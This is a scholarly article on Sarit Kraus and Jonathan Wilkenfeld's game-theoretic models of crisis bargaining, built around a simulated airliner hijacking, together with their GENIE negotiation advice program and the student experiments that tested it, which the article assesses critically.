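# Sarit Kraus and Jonathan Wilkenfeld's computational models of international crisis negotiation

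## The collaboration, its aims and the simulated crises

In 1990 the computer scientist Sarit Kraus and the political scientist Jonathan Wilkenfeld began presenting mathematical models of how parties bargain in an international crisis, meaning a conflict that threatens basic values, leaves little time to respond and may turn violent. Over the next eighteen years they and their colleagues built software based on these models. One program, GENIE, advised a person playing a role in a simulated crisis, and later programs played roles themselves and bargained with people. The work draws on game theory, the study of foreign policy and artificial intelligence, and much of its evidence comes from students acting out invented crises.

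### Two researchers at Maryland

Kraus received her doctorate from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 1989 with a thesis on planning and communication among agents, which are programs that pursue goals on their own. As part of that research she wrote a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers make alliances in private talks and are free to betray them. Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann describe a system that negotiated successfully with human partners under such conditions. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, Kraus was at the University of Maryland from 1988 to 1990, first as a research assistant and then as a visiting assistant professor. In 1991 she moved to Bar-Ilan University in Israel but kept an adjunct post at Maryland until 2017, which must have made a long-distance partnership easier.

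Wilkenfeld had been teaching at Maryland since 1969. With Michael Brecher he directed the International Crisis Behavior Project, which began compiling twentieth-century crises in 1977 so that researchers could compare them statistically. He also ran a teaching project, now called the ICONS Project (International Communication and Negotiation Simulations), which he and his colleague Richard Brecht founded in 1982 to connect classes at different institutions in joint simulations. According to a grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research awards, students in Connecticut took part by electronic mail and live teleconference through a central computer at Maryland. Maryland supplied the scenario. *From Poughkeepsie to Peoria to the Persian Gulf* reports that at Marist College, politics students wrote the messages, advanced French students translated them, and a teacher had to certify the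 French before a message was sent.

Wilkenfeld had years of experience running negotiations by computer and had students to take part in them. The GENIE experiments later used the ICONS message system to transmit offers.

The earliest joint work listed on Wilkenfeld's University of Maryland CV is a set of papers given at AI meetings in Tel Aviv, Boston and San Antonio in 1990. The bargaining model appeared at two of the main AI conferences the next year. *The Hostage Crisis Simulation* (Kraus, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 1992) reported the first runs with students, and *A Strategic Negotiations Model with Applications to an International Crisis* (Kraus and Wilkenfeld, 1993) set out the theory with its proofs. Two papers followed in 1995. One, written with Gilad Zlotkin, extended the mathematics, and the other, *GENIE* (Wilkenfeld, Kraus and colleagues, 1995), described the advice program and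 an experiment with it.

Kraus and Wilkenfeld had a grant from the federally funded United States Institute of Peace from 1995 to 1997. They summarized their experiments of 1991 to 1996, all with Maryland undergraduates, in a chapter of *New Approaches to International Negotiation and Mediation*, which Sisk (1999) edited for the institute. Their work on programs that bargained with people came last, and they published it between 2006 and 2008 with Raz Lin, Penina Hoz-Weiss and others. One of the test cases was a fishing dispute between Canada and Spain.

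### Why crises, and what AI was for

Political scientists studied crises because the stakes are high, but they also worried about how intense strain affects the people managing them. According to Wilkenfeld and colleagues' summary of the literature, it narrows attention, makes thinking rigid and distorts the sense of time. Information also accumulates during a crisis, and in their chapter for Sisk, Wilkenfeld and Kraus argue that decision makers who cannot find or weigh what they need in time fall back on past experience, long-held beliefs and analogies with cases that only seem comparable.

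On this diagnosis, bad outcomes are largely failures of calculation, so a computer looks like a natural remedy. Someone who thinks crises go wrong because governments misread each other's intentions, or because one of them wants to fight, will expect less help from a computer.

AI researchers were also interested, because by 1990 their field was discarding three assumptions that were usual in work on planning: a static world, no deadlines and a single agent. Researchers who studied several agents had often given them a common task. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Zlotkin had modelled agents with separate interests but, as Kraus and Wilkenfeld point out, without considering how the passage of time affects a negotiation. Time matters a great deal in a crisis, and delay can help one side while hurting the other. A crisis with few players and few issues was also much simpler than Diplomacy, so Kraus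 and Wilkenfeld could isolate one aspect of bargaining, prove theorems about it and then test them with computer models and people.

In 1993 Kraus and Wilkenfeld wrote that their "long term objective is the creation of a prototype automated negotiator", meaning a program that plays one party in a negotiation and exchanges offers and messages with a person. It would be part of a simulated environment "in which negotiators can be trained and where experiments can be conducted". They developed the formal theory first because the program would need strategies to follow.

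By 1999 the emphasis had shifted towards advice. In the chapter for Sisk, Wilkenfeld and Kraus put a model of negotiation and a decision support system at the core of the project. A decision support system is a program that helps people compare options but leaves the decision to them. They expected the system to help its user "secure a better deal". They also expected the other parties to benefit, because the system "can help prevent 'I-win-at-your-expense' outcomes".

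These statements give AI four uses in diplomacy: analysing a crisis, training negotiators, advising a negotiator during the talks, and taking part as a negotiator. The fourth use was limited to simulations for experiments and training, and the 1993 paper does not propose that a program speak for a government in a real emergency. They were bolder about advice. In the 1999 chapter they wrote that decision makers could enter an ongoing crisis into GENIE, with their best estimates of what each party wants, and get projections of the proposed outcomes.

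The uses also overlap. *The negotiation training model* (1998), by Wilkenfeld, Kraus and Kim Holley, presents the advice program as a training tool for people who must analyse too much in too little time. In a lecture at Oxford, Kraus (2017) still sorted her work in much the same way, saying that agents can help people, replace them or train them, though her examples were now drivers, speech therapists and police interviewers.

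### The hijacking

Nearly all the work of the 1990s uses one hijacking scenario. In the version that Kraus and Wilkenfeld modelled, hijackers seize a commercial airliner flying from Europe to Israel and force it to land at Cairo International Airport. Most of the passengers are Israeli. The hijackers are Palestinian, but at first nobody knows which group they belong to, so it is unclear how seriously to take their threats. They later demand safe passage and the release of Arab prisoners from Israeli jails, which hold 800 such prisoners in the model. Egypt, the third party, acts as a mediator but has its own interests.

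The crisis can end in six ways:

1. Israel sends troops to rescue the hostages.
2. Egypt attempts the rescue with its own troops.
3. The hijackers blow up the plane with everyone aboard.
4. Israel and the hijackers agree to exchange prisoners for hostages, with safe passage for the hijackers.
5. Egypt and the hijackers agree on safe passage in return for the hostages, and no prisoners go free.
6. The hijackers give up.

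Israel wants its passengers back and few casualties among its soldiers. The hijackers want the prisoners freed and a way out. For both, however, the designers gave much more weight to long-term outcomes, namely whether Israel can still deter terrorism and how much the affair damages its image and its relations with the United States and Egypt. Egypt's objectives are all long-term. It wants to show that it controls the situation, protect its image at home and keep its relations with other Arab countries intact.

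Each pair of parties has its own business to settle.

| Pair | What they negotiate |
|---|---|
| Israel and the hijackers | How many prisoners Israel will release for all the hostages |
| Israel and Egypt | Israel wants information about the plane, the hijackers and their weapons, help during an Israeli operation, and a ban on the hijackers' access to the media. Egypt wants Israeli help during an Egyptian operation, and may press Israel to accept the hijackers' offer |
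| Egypt and the hijackers | The hijackers want access to the media. Egypt wants them to give up, to settle for safe passage or to accept an Israeli offer |

The number of prisoners is the only item the parties can divide, and the mathematics is mainly about that number. The other items still affect how many prisoners are released. For example, if Egypt tells Israel where the hijackers are and what they carry, an Israeli raid is more likely to succeed, and Israel has less reason to release prisoners in exchange for the hostages.

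Time generally helps the hijackers and hurts the two governments. Every period of delay brings the hijackers' cause more publicity and makes Israel and Egypt look worse at home and abroad. Delay also changes a raid's chance of success, though not always in the same direction, because troops get time to prepare, night falls or ends, the weather may get worse, and the people on the plane tire. After period 10 of the game, delay begins to hurt the hijackers too. Wilkenfeld and colleagues suggest that the media's sympathy may move from the prisoners to the hostages, whose condition is getting worse.

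Kraus and Wilkenfeld invented a hijacking, although there had been plenty of real ones in the previous twenty years, because they thought a historical case would make the model more complex and harder to generalise. They also left out the United States and Syria as players, and Israel's option of kidnapping a prominent Palestinian leader, because they judged that the gain in reliability would not justify the added complexity. This is a reasonable way to build a first model, but it means that the scores and probabilities cannot be checked against a historical record. They rest on the judgement of the designers and of the regional and negotiation specialists they consulted.

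The students in the 1992 report played the Cairo version. For the experiment published in 1995, Wilkenfeld and colleagues moved the story to South Asia to reduce student bias. In this version, Sikh hijackers land a plane in Pakistan that was flying from Europe to India with mostly Indian passengers, and demand the release of up to 800 Sikh prisoners from Indian jails. India takes Israel's place and Pakistan takes Egypt's, with the same six outcomes and the same kinds of request between each pair of parties. They do not say what bias they meant. Presumably American undergraduates in the early 1990s were more likely to have strong feelings about Israel and the Palestinians than about Punjab, and students who acted on those feelings would have shown little about how people bargain for the goals they are assigned.

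### Scores, threats and stable strategies

The instruction sheet expressed those goals in utility points, the numbers a simulation's designers use to score each outcome for each party. Each objective carries some points, and an outcome's score is the sum of the points for the objectives it serves. Because a raid may fail, its score is an average weighted by the odds. Suppose, using invented figures, that a successful raid is worth 700 points to India, a failed one is worth 200, and the chance of success is 60 per cent. The raid is then worth 0.6 × 700 + 0.4 × 200 = 500 points. If a deal to release 300 prisoners is worth 550, India should prefer the deal. But if Pakistan shares what it knows about the plane and the chance of success rises to 80 per cent, the raid is worth 600 points and India should prefer the raid.

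Wilkenfeld and colleagues call these points a description of the crisis, from which each player forms his or her own preferences, so the points are not quite what economists call utility. A cautious player may well prefer a guaranteed 550 points to a gamble that averages 600, and that would not be a mistake.

Launching the raid is one way of opting out, which means ending the negotiation by unilateral action. Pakistan can opt out by sending in troops, and the hijackers by blowing up the plane. The option matters even if nobody uses it, because a party that cares only about its score will refuse any deal worth less to it than opting out. But the value of opting out changes with every period and every favour that Pakistan grants, and a person under pressure will struggle to keep track of it. Kraus and Wilkenfeld wanted a decision support system to do this. In the example, it would show the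 Indian player that the raid's value had risen from 500 points to 600, and leave the player to decide whether to order it.

A strategy is a complete plan of what to offer, and how to answer every possible offer, at each stage of the talks. Finding good strategies requires a way to tell which threats a party would really carry out. Suppose the hijackers announce that they will blow up the plane unless India frees 500 prisoners. India believes them and frees 500, because it prefers that to losing the plane or risking a raid, but it will not free any more. Neither side could have done better by changing its own plan while the other's stayed the same, and game theorists call such a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium. Kraus and Wilkenfeld note that this condition excludes very little when parties bargain by turns. Here it is met even though the hijackers' threat is a bluff. In the model they prefer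 any agreement to blowing up the plane, so if India had refused, they would have done better to make another offer.

Kraus and Wilkenfeld therefore use a stricter test, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires that no party can gain by deviating from its strategy at any point in the game, whatever has happened before. The hijackers' threat fails this test at the point after India refuses, which the original plans would never have reached. India's threat to send in troops passes if the raid is worth more to India than any deal it can still expect. India would then launch the raid, so the hijackers have to take it into account when they make offers.

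## The theory: bargaining when one side gains from delay

The model that Kraus and Wilkenfeld published in 1993 adapts an older one from economics. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied two players who have to agree on how to divide a pie. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal. Game theorists call this procedure alternating offers. The talks have no final round, but Rubinstein proved that what the players lose by waiting is enough to determine the division. Suppose each player loses a fixed amount in each period of delay. If the first proposer loses less than the other player, the only division in subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the first proposer the whole pie. If the first proposer loses more, he or she gets only a share equal to what the other player loses in one period. Rubinstein also solved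 the case in which the pie loses a constant percentage of its value each period. If both players keep 90 per cent of the value after a period's wait, the first proposer gets about 53 per cent of the pie.

Both of these players lose from delay, and neither can walk away. In 1984 Avner Shaked and John Sutton extended the model so that a player could leave. As Kraus and Wilkenfeld describe Shaked and Sutton's version, the value of leaving stays fixed relative to the value of a deal, so if leaving is as good as getting 40 per cent of the pie today, it is as good as getting 40 per cent next week. These assumptions do not fit a hijacking, in which the hijackers gain from delay, both sides can end the talks by force, and a raid may be worse than a given deal in one period and better in the next. Kraus and Wilkenfeld changed the model on each of these points.

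### The rules and the assumptions

Two parties divide M units of something both want. The Initiator starts the crisis and gains from delay, while the Participant is in it unwillingly and loses from delay. In the hijacking, the units are prisoners. Kraus and Wilkenfeld assume that any deal frees at least one of the 800, so the parties bargain over the other 799. In period 0, one party makes an offer, and the other accepts, refuses or opts out. A party that refuses makes its own offer in period 1, and so on without limit. Earlier offers are not binding. A party can opt out only when answering an offer, so a government whose turn it is to propose must make an offer before it can send in troops.

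Each period of delay changes the Initiator's payoff by c_I, which is positive, and the Participant's by c_P, which is negative. Both are measured in units of the thing being divided. If c_I is 3, the Initiator is as happy with 97 prisoners next period as with 100 now. For the hijacking, Kraus and Wilkenfeld calculated these numbers by dividing the utility points a party gains or loses each period by the points it attaches to one prisoner. To use invented figures, if a period's publicity is worth 6 points to the hijackers and each freed prisoner is worth 2, then c_I = 3.

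The theorems rest on six assumptions, which Kraus and Wilkenfeld number from A0 to A5:

- **A0.** Both parties like endless talk, with no agreement and no opting out, less than any other outcome.
- **A1.** Among agreements in the same period, each party prefers the one that gives it more units.
- **A2.** Each period of delay changes the value of an agreement by the same fixed amount, upwards for the Initiator and downwards for the Participant.
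- **A3.** If the talks are going to end with someone opting out, the Participant wants that to happen sooner and the Initiator wants it later.
- **A4.** The Participant prefers the worst deal it would take now to the worst deal it would take next period. The Initiator also prefers that first deal to an end by opting out next period.
- **A5.** In period 0 there is at least one deal that the Participant prefers to opting out.

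The "worst deal it would take" in A4 is the central quantity of the theory. For each period t, it is the agreement that gives the Initiator the most units while the Participant still prefers it to opting out in that period. The Initiator's share in that agreement is the Participant's limit, L_t. If Israel would free 100 prisoners in period 0 rather than launch a raid, but would launch the raid rather than free 101, then L_0 = 100. If the raid had better prospects, the limit would be lower.

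Kraus and Wilkenfeld thought this description also fit situations other than hijackings, such as a company fighting a government ban on advertising a harmful product. While the case is in court, the company keeps selling the product, which continues to harm the public.

### When the parties settle, and on what terms

Under these assumptions, the parties agree in period 0 or period 1. The table gives the results for cases where some deal is still possible in period 1 and the limit falls by no more than c_I per period. The last column is an example with invented numbers (L_0 = 100, L_1 = 99 and c_I = 3).

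| Who offers first | What a period's delay costs the Participant | What the Initiator gets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | Any amount | L_0 units in period 0 | 100 in period 0 |
| Participant | At least c_I + 1 | L_1 + c_I + 1 units in period 0 | With c_P = -5, 103 in period 0 |
| Participant | Less than c_I + 1 | L_1 units in period 1 | With c_P = -3, 99 in period 1 |

The Initiator asks for 100 in its opening offer, and the Participant accepts. Opting out would be worse for the Participant, by the definition of the limit. It could refuse and make its own offer next period, but by then it would have lost more from another period of delay, and the Initiator would be in no greater hurry to settle. If the Initiator had asked for 101, the Participant would have opted out, because a raid now is better for it than 101 now or any deal it could expect later. The Initiator has no reason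 to ask for less than 100.

Now suppose the Participant makes the first offer, with c_P = -5. If the Initiator refuses, it will make the offer in period 1 and can get 99. It will also gain 3 from the extra period, so refusing is worth 99 + 3 = 102 to it now. The Participant must therefore offer 103. This is more than its limit of 100, but it cannot opt out in a period when it makes the offer. Its alternative is to wait and concede 99 in period 1. Since it loses 5 by waiting, that is as bad as conceding 99 + 5 = 104 now, so it is slightly better off offering 103.

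With c_P = -3, the Participant loses only 99 + 3 = 102 by waiting. It will not offer more than that, and the Initiator wants more. An offer of exactly 102 would leave both of them indifferent, and in Kraus and Wilkenfeld's proof the Initiator refuses it. The talks therefore go on to period 1, where the Initiator asks for 99 and the Participant, which can now opt out, accepts. Although the Initiator gains a lot from delay, it cannot prolong the talks further, because the Participant would opt out if the Initiator asked for more than 99. Kraus and Wilkenfeld associate this case with programs that share a resource, when one of them can keep using it until they agree on how to share it.

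Making the first offer is an advantage in Rubinstein's model but a disadvantage in this one. The Initiator gets 100 if it makes the first offer and 103 if a Participant with c_P = -5 does, so each side would rather let the other begin. *The Function of Time in Cooperative Negotiations* (Kraus and Wilkenfeld, 1991) gives a similar example in which both sides lose from delay and both can opt out. Two programs must paint a wall that divides into 20 pieces, and one has the brush and the other has the paint. Each paints 10 pieces if the owner of the brush makes the first offer, but if the owner of the paint does, it paints 11 and the other paints 9.

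In the hijacking case, Kraus and Wilkenfeld explain that a Participant who makes the first offer delays its own threat to opt out by one period, which benefits the Initiator. They concede that the Initiator would lose part of this advantage if both sides could opt out in any period. Sloof's experiment in *Opting Out* (2005) lends weight to this concession, since it broadly supported the theoretical prediction that the side making the first offer has much more bargaining power if it too can leave after a refusal. A real government can order a raid while its own offer is still on the table, so the three extra prisoners in the example result more from the model's rules than from the nature of hijackings.

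The importance of the limit is more robust, since the limit appears in every row of the table. A party that gains from every period of delay could hold out for everything if the other side had no way to end the talks, so the Participant's bargaining power comes from its ability to opt out. The Initiator's threat to blow up the plane is a bluff and does not affect the terms.

Help with a raid is therefore valuable even if the raid never takes place. Suppose information from Egypt lowers Israel's limit from 100 prisoners to 80. Hijackers who make the first offer will then ask for 80, and Israel will release 20 fewer prisoners without launching a raid. Kraus and Wilkenfeld suggest that a player could use the theorems this way to work out how it wants Egypt to behave.

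The theorems also cover cases where a deal is impossible or soon will be. If Israel prefers a raid to every possible deal from the start, A5 fails, and Israel opts out as soon as the hijackers have made an offer. If a deal is possible in period 0 but not in period 1, and Israel makes the first offer, it offers the least that the hijackers would prefer to a raid.

When Kraus and Wilkenfeld put the hijacking's numbers into the model, Israel's loss from delay was greater than c_I + 1 whatever Egypt did. The condition on the falling limit also held, except when Egypt neither gave Israel information nor helped the hijackers. In the other cases, the theory predicts a deal in the first period. Delay starts to hurt the hijackers after period 10, but that doesn't change this prediction as long as it hurts them less than it hurts Israel.

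Assumption A3 requires that Israel prefer to opt out as early as possible, but by the designers' own figures the best time for the raid was period 3. Kraus and Wilkenfeld deal with this in a footnote by counting Israel's decision to raid, made in the first period, as the moment of opting out. This makes the model less realistic, because a government that has decided to attack in two days' time can keep talking until then, and has good reasons to, whereas in the model the decision ends the talks.

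### A third party with its own deal

In the two-party model, Egypt's behaviour is fixed and both sides know it. Wilkenfeld and colleagues describe a version in which the third party, now Pakistan, takes part in the bargaining. In each period, one party makes an offer to one of the others, who accepts, refuses or opts out. The remaining party can also opt out. The crisis can end with a deal between India and the hijackers on a number of prisoners, or between Pakistan and the hijackers on safe passage.

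If all three parties play subgame-perfect equilibrium strategies, the hijackers take safe passage from Pakistan in period 10, when delay stops helping them, without getting any prisoners released.

The players' preferences explain most of the difference between this outcome and a deal for 100 prisoners in period 0. The hijackers prefer any deal with India to safe passage, which they regard as defeat. But India and Pakistan both prefer safe passage, at any time, to any release of prisoners or any raid. India therefore has no reason to attack, or to free even one prisoner, if it can expect the hijackers to leave with nothing later. In the two-party game, the hijackers had to settle quickly because Israel would otherwise opt out, and Israel had to release prisoners because its only alternative was a raid. When safe passage is available, India can do better by waiting than by doing either. The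 hijackers can then expect only safe passage, so they hold out while the publicity benefits them and stop at period 10, after which waiting makes them worse off.

India and Pakistan would prefer the same deal ten periods earlier, but they cannot get it because the hijackers have no reason to accept it that early.

Letting Pakistan bargain, instead of fixing its behaviour in advance, changes the prediction of who signs the deal, when they sign it, and whether any prisoners go free. The new result depends just as heavily on how India ranks the outcomes. If the Indian government thought it humiliating to let the hijackers fly away, it might prefer a raid with good odds to safe passage. India's threat to attack would then matter again, and the argument for waiting until period 10 would no longer hold.

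Negotiations among three parties can still end quickly. In Kraus and Wilkenfeld's *Negotiations Over Time in a Multi-Agent Environment* (1991), three robots on a satellite have to move a telescope. Any two can do the work, but the tools are spread among all three, and any robot can wreck the job by opting out. All three want it done soon, and Kraus and Wilkenfeld found that in such cases equilibrium play leads to agreement with little or no delay. The ten-period wait in the hijacking occurs because one party gains from waiting and the other two prefer its eventual defeat to anything they could do sooner.

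Later work in economics suggests some caution about predicting a single outcome when a party can choose between partners. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. They find that subgame-perfect equilibrium permits a wide range of prices, as well as costly delays and sales to the wrong buyer. The equilibrium test alone therefore does not guarantee a unique prediction. However, their market differs from a hijacking in many ways, and Wilkenfeld and colleagues' strong assumptions about the parties' preferences may well be enough to rule out multiple outcomes.

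### What each side knows

All these results require full information. The hijackers must know how good India's raid would be, India must know how much the hijackers gain from a day of television coverage, and each must know that the other knows.

Wilkenfeld and colleagues give several reasons for assuming that players know each other's objectives. Parties to a long conflict have learned each other's aims through their past dealings. A player can also know everyone's objectives without knowing everything about the situation. The hijackers, for instance, do not learn what India and Pakistan tell each other. As a practical matter, people who play the simulation several times in different roles, whether for training or for an experiment, should work from the same facts each time.

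The practical reason is sound, but it applies to the design of experiments, not to real crises. The argument that the parties have long known each other is more convincing for India and Pakistan than for a few hijackers whose group, in the Cairo version, nobody can identify at first. The point about private messages weakens the two-party theorem more than it supports it, because India's limit depends on what Pakistan has told it. Hijackers who do not know what Pakistan has said do not know how much they can safely demand. They may ask for 100 when the limit has fallen to 80, and India will then attack.

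Game theorists handle this kind of uncertainty by giving each party a set of probabilities about the other, which it revises after every offer and refusal. If the hijackers turn down a generous offer, for example, India may conclude that delay is worth more to them than it had thought. The hijackers know this, and may refuse to create that impression. Kraus and Wilkenfeld (1993) wrote about revising beliefs in a workshop paper, *The updating of beliefs in negotiations under time constraints with uncertainty*.

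Kraus, Wilkenfeld and Zlotkin extended the theory more fully in *Multiagent negotiation under time constraints* (1995). They moved from hijackers to programs that share a resource or divide up tasks, and covered both complete and incomplete information, including cases where some parties gain from delay while others lose. They report that programs following the prescribed strategies, which are simple and stable, reach efficient agreements without delay, even when the environment changes during the talks. This is a little surprising, because in 1993 Kraus and Wilkenfeld had expected delays to appear once they dropped the assumption of full information.

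### Promises, preferences and the authors' doubts

Kraus and Wilkenfeld also assume that something enforces commitments. Designers can build enforcement into programs that share a printer, but nobody can guarantee it in a hijacking. If the hijackers release the passengers first, Israel can keep its prisoners, and if Israel releases the prisoners first, the hijackers can keep some passengers and ask for more. A deal for 100 prisoners that both sides prefer to a raid may fail because neither will go first. The safe-passage deal has the same weakness, since the hijackers have to trust Pakistan to let them leave.

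The designers specify the parties' preferences, and the predictions are sensitive to them. When the Initiator makes the first offer, misjudging the Participant's limit by 50 prisoners puts the predicted deal off by 50. In the worked example, reducing the Participant's loss due to delay from 5 units to 3 moved the settlement to another period. The model is also restricted, as Kraus and Wilkenfeld acknowledge, to parties that care only about how and when the crisis ends, so they never regret an offer or resent a refusal. It cannot represent a government that would agree to release 100 prisoners if the hijackers demanded that at the start, but not after they had gone on television to reject its offer of 90.

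Kraus and Wilkenfeld suspected that real crises, and even simulated ones, would not end in agreement in the first or second period, as their theorems imply. They attributed this to the model's assumptions of full information and a fixed third party, and planned models without them. Kraus, Hoz-Weiss, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2008) later used a different model for a program that negotiated with people, in which there was a deadline and the outcome of opting out was uncertain.

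The strategies can be useful to a program even if they describe people badly. In *The Function of Time in Cooperative Negotiations*, Kraus and Wilkenfeld explain that a designer could have the program identify the type of situation, then use the costs of delay and the value of opting out to calculate its offers. The designer could even publish the strategy, because an opponent who knew it could do no better than to play the matching one. This protects the program against a clever opponent, but it doesn't help the program take advantage of a person's mistakes or deal with someone who turns down an offer of 103 prisoners out of anger.

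## GENIE and the experiments with human negotiators

To use the theory during a crisis, a negotiator has to know what each outcome is worth to each party. Harris, Kraus and Wilkenfeld (1991), in *A Decision Support System for Generalized Negotiations*, counted 35 possible outcomes of the hijacking in each of 50 periods. A player would have to consider 5,250 scores to cover them all for all three parties. GENIE calculates these scores and displays the ones a player asks for.

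### One player at the screen

A student playing Egypt in the Cairo version, for example, uses a mouse to fill in a three-part outline on her main screen. First she ticks the parties whose scores she wants to see, such as Israel and Egypt. Then she picks the outcomes to compare: an Israeli raid, a surrender by the hijackers, a deal for 400 prisoners and a deal for 500. Finally she describes the state of the world in which they would happen. She sets the time to period 6 and assumes that the press is kept away from the hijackers and that Egyptian troops will fight an Israeli rescue force. She hasn't decided how much to tell Israel about the plane, so she ticks both 0 per cent and 75 per cent of the information.

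GENIE then draws bars for the scores and gives the odds that the raid will succeed. In this example, which comes from Harris and colleagues, Egypt does best if Israel and the hijackers make a deal, so the student has a reason to press Israel to negotiate. If she selects a range of periods instead of one, GENIE draws lines that show how each score changes over time, with the odds averaged in, so she can see whether an outcome is worth waiting for.

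Wilkenfeld and colleagues describe two further tools. One finds and highlights outcomes that are good for all three parties, or for any two the user selects. Doing this by hand would take far too long in a crisis, since comparing four outcomes over 20 periods for three parties means working out 240 scores, which they put at 2,400 calculations. A player who decides that one opponent is weak or irrational can drop that party from the search.

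The other tool, called the scratch pad, compares an offer with the value of opting out. It calculates the player's reservation price, meaning the score she can be sure of in the worst case if the talks fail. It also finds the best period to opt out, and a settlement worth at least as much as doing so. In Wilkenfeld and colleagues' example for India, the worst case may be that the hijackers blow up the plane. Under the 1993 theory that threat is a bluff, so a player who relied on the scratch pad might accept a worse deal than she could get according to the theory.

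The user can also set each opponent's attitude to risk. A risk-averse government prefers a guaranteed 500 points to a raid that averages 500, while a risk-prone one prefers the raid. GENIE adjusts the opponent's scores for risky outcomes to match the chosen setting. The user has to guess the right setting from how the opponent behaves during the talks.

GENIE does not recommend moves, compute equilibrium strategies, or help the negotiator persuade the other parties. To persuade them, she switches to the message system, and her GENIE settings are unchanged when she returns.

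Many researchers were building negotiation programs in these years. PERSUADER drew on past cases to suggest compromises and arguments to a whole group, while MEDIATOR helped a human mediator combine the parties' views of the problem into one. GENIE served a single negotiator, and Wilkenfeld and colleagues considered NEGOPLAN the program most similar to it. NEGOPLAN used logical rules to predict how an opponent would react to a proposal, and its designers had also tried it on a hostage crisis. Its user had to start from an initial position and work forwards, whereas GENIE's user could go directly to any position. However, NEGOPLAN's user could add new issues and preferences during the talks, which GENIE did not allow. In 1995 a programmer still had to recompile GENIE's code for every new scenario, although work had begun on a version that users could adapt themselves.

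### The 1995 experiment

GENIE's first users were students in eight simulations of the Middle East version. Many had little or no experience with computers, and new players got a 30- to 45-minute talk and about 15 minutes of practice. According to Harris and colleagues, the most important features were those that let players see several parties' viewpoints, project scores into the future and compare states of the world. Kraus and colleagues reported in 1992 that players' performance improved with exposure to such tools, but called their findings preliminary.

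Wilkenfeld and colleagues published a more careful test in 1995. Studies of decision support in business had found benefits in some cases and harm in others, so it was unclear whether GENIE would help. They recruited 57 Maryland undergraduates from advanced political science courses and divided them into 19 groups of three, with one student each playing India, Pakistan and the hijackers. The Pakistani player had GENIE in ten of the groups, and nobody had it in the other nine. The experimenters paid all the players according to the utility points they earned, and did not tell those without GENIE that it existed.

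The researchers gave GENIE to only one player in each group because earlier research suggested that skilled negotiators do not necessarily benefit from their skill when everyone else is skilled too. They chose the player representing Pakistan because Pakistan's role as a possible mediator set it apart from the other two parties.

Both groups of students trained for two hours. GENIE users practised with the program, and the others learned to calculate scores from written materials with the same information. The two groups' results on a quiz afterwards differed by only three percentage points. Any difference between them in the simulation was therefore unlikely to come from knowledge or arithmetic.

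| Result | With GENIE (10 groups) | Without GENIE (9 groups) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's mean score, out of 1,000 | 599 | 471 | 0.12 |
| Hijackers' mean score, out of 1,000 | 567 | 473 | 0.16 |
| India's mean score, out of 1,000 | 443 | 454 | 0.43 |
| Mean group total, out of 3,000 | 1,610 | 1,397 | 0.14 |
| Groups that reached agreement | 7 of 10 | 4 of 9 | 0.121 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if GENIE had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. None of these results is close to that threshold. The tests were also one-tailed, so they counted only differences in the direction the experimenters expected. A two-tailed test would roughly double the value for Pakistan's score to 0.24. For the agreements, an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a one-tailed value of about 0.25.

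GENIE may still have been useful. An advantage of 128 points would matter a great deal if it were real, but individual scores varied so much that the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 100 points to a gain of about 360. The experimenters would have needed around 40 groups of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a true gain of 128 points.

Wilkenfeld and colleagues suggest that GENIE users steered the talks towards outcomes that were better for everyone, though none of them openly shared GENIE's figures or revealed that they had it. The averages only partly fit this, because the whole increase in the group total went to Pakistan and the hijackers, while India did slightly worse. Adding the scores together also assumes, without support from the design, that a point for the hijackers is as good as a point for India.

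In eight of the 19 groups, a party ended the talks with military action. The theory predicts an agreement in this scenario, so the students often departed from its prediction, as Kraus and Wilkenfeld had expected people would.

GENIE's clear effect was on players' motives. After the simulation, the players ranked the reasons for their actions, with 1 as the strongest. Players without GENIE gave upholding a principle a mean rank of 1.9, against 4.4 for GENIE users (p = 0.003). GENIE users put more weight on earning points, with a mean rank of 2.3 against 3.6 (p = 0.061). The published table labels these tests one-tailed as well, but the test statistics beside them imply that the p-values are two-tailed, which would make the evidence a little stronger than the label suggests.

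### The stronger claims of 1999

Wilkenfeld and Kraus wrote about these results with much more confidence in their chapter for Sisk. They say the results "confirm" that talks with a GENIE user present are more likely to end in agreement. In the 1995 experiment, seven groups in ten with a GENIE user reached agreement, compared with four in nine without one, a difference the original paper had called "not statistically significant". They also write that GENIE users "consistently 'won'" against players without it, and that when all sides had it, they reached better agreements overall.

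Some of these claims must rest on other runs. The 1995 experiment never gave GENIE to all three players, because the researchers were interested in the individual user. According to the chapter, the earliest experiments showed that users scored higher on average whichever party they played, but it gives no scores, numbers of groups or significance tests. Wilkenfeld, Kraus and Holley also describe the results in *The negotiation training model* as preliminary, so those results do not settle the matter. Unless the other runs were far more decisive than the one with published figures, "consistently" is too strong. The experiments provide some evidence that GENIE helps, and they justify a larger trial.

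### Messages, ways of thinking and mediators

The chapter for Sisk also reports that when the parties reached agreement, Pakistan had sent almost the same number of messages to India as to the hijackers. When they did not, it had sent three times as many to India. Wilkenfeld and Kraus conclude that Pakistan helped bring about peaceful endings by keeping both channels open. That may be true, but the causation could also run the other way. A Pakistani player who had given up on the hijackers, or was arranging help for an Indian raid, would naturally write mostly to India. To test their conclusion, the experimenters would have had to tell some players to divide their messages evenly.

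A later series of experiments examined cognitive complexity, which is roughly how many perspectives a person can take into account and combine. Wilkenfeld and Kraus expected people with higher cognitive complexity to cope better with a crisis and get better deals. Students who had it became more proficient with GENIE and mastered more of its functions. But overall, cognitive complexity was not related to a player's score or the chance of agreement.

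Two narrower results were positive. Greater complexity went with higher scores among students whose assigned party resembled them in character and motives. This is weak evidence, since researchers who divide up a null result can often find a subgroup that fits their hypothesis. Students who had already learned about international politics and negotiation were also much better at reaching agreement, a finding of more practical interest.

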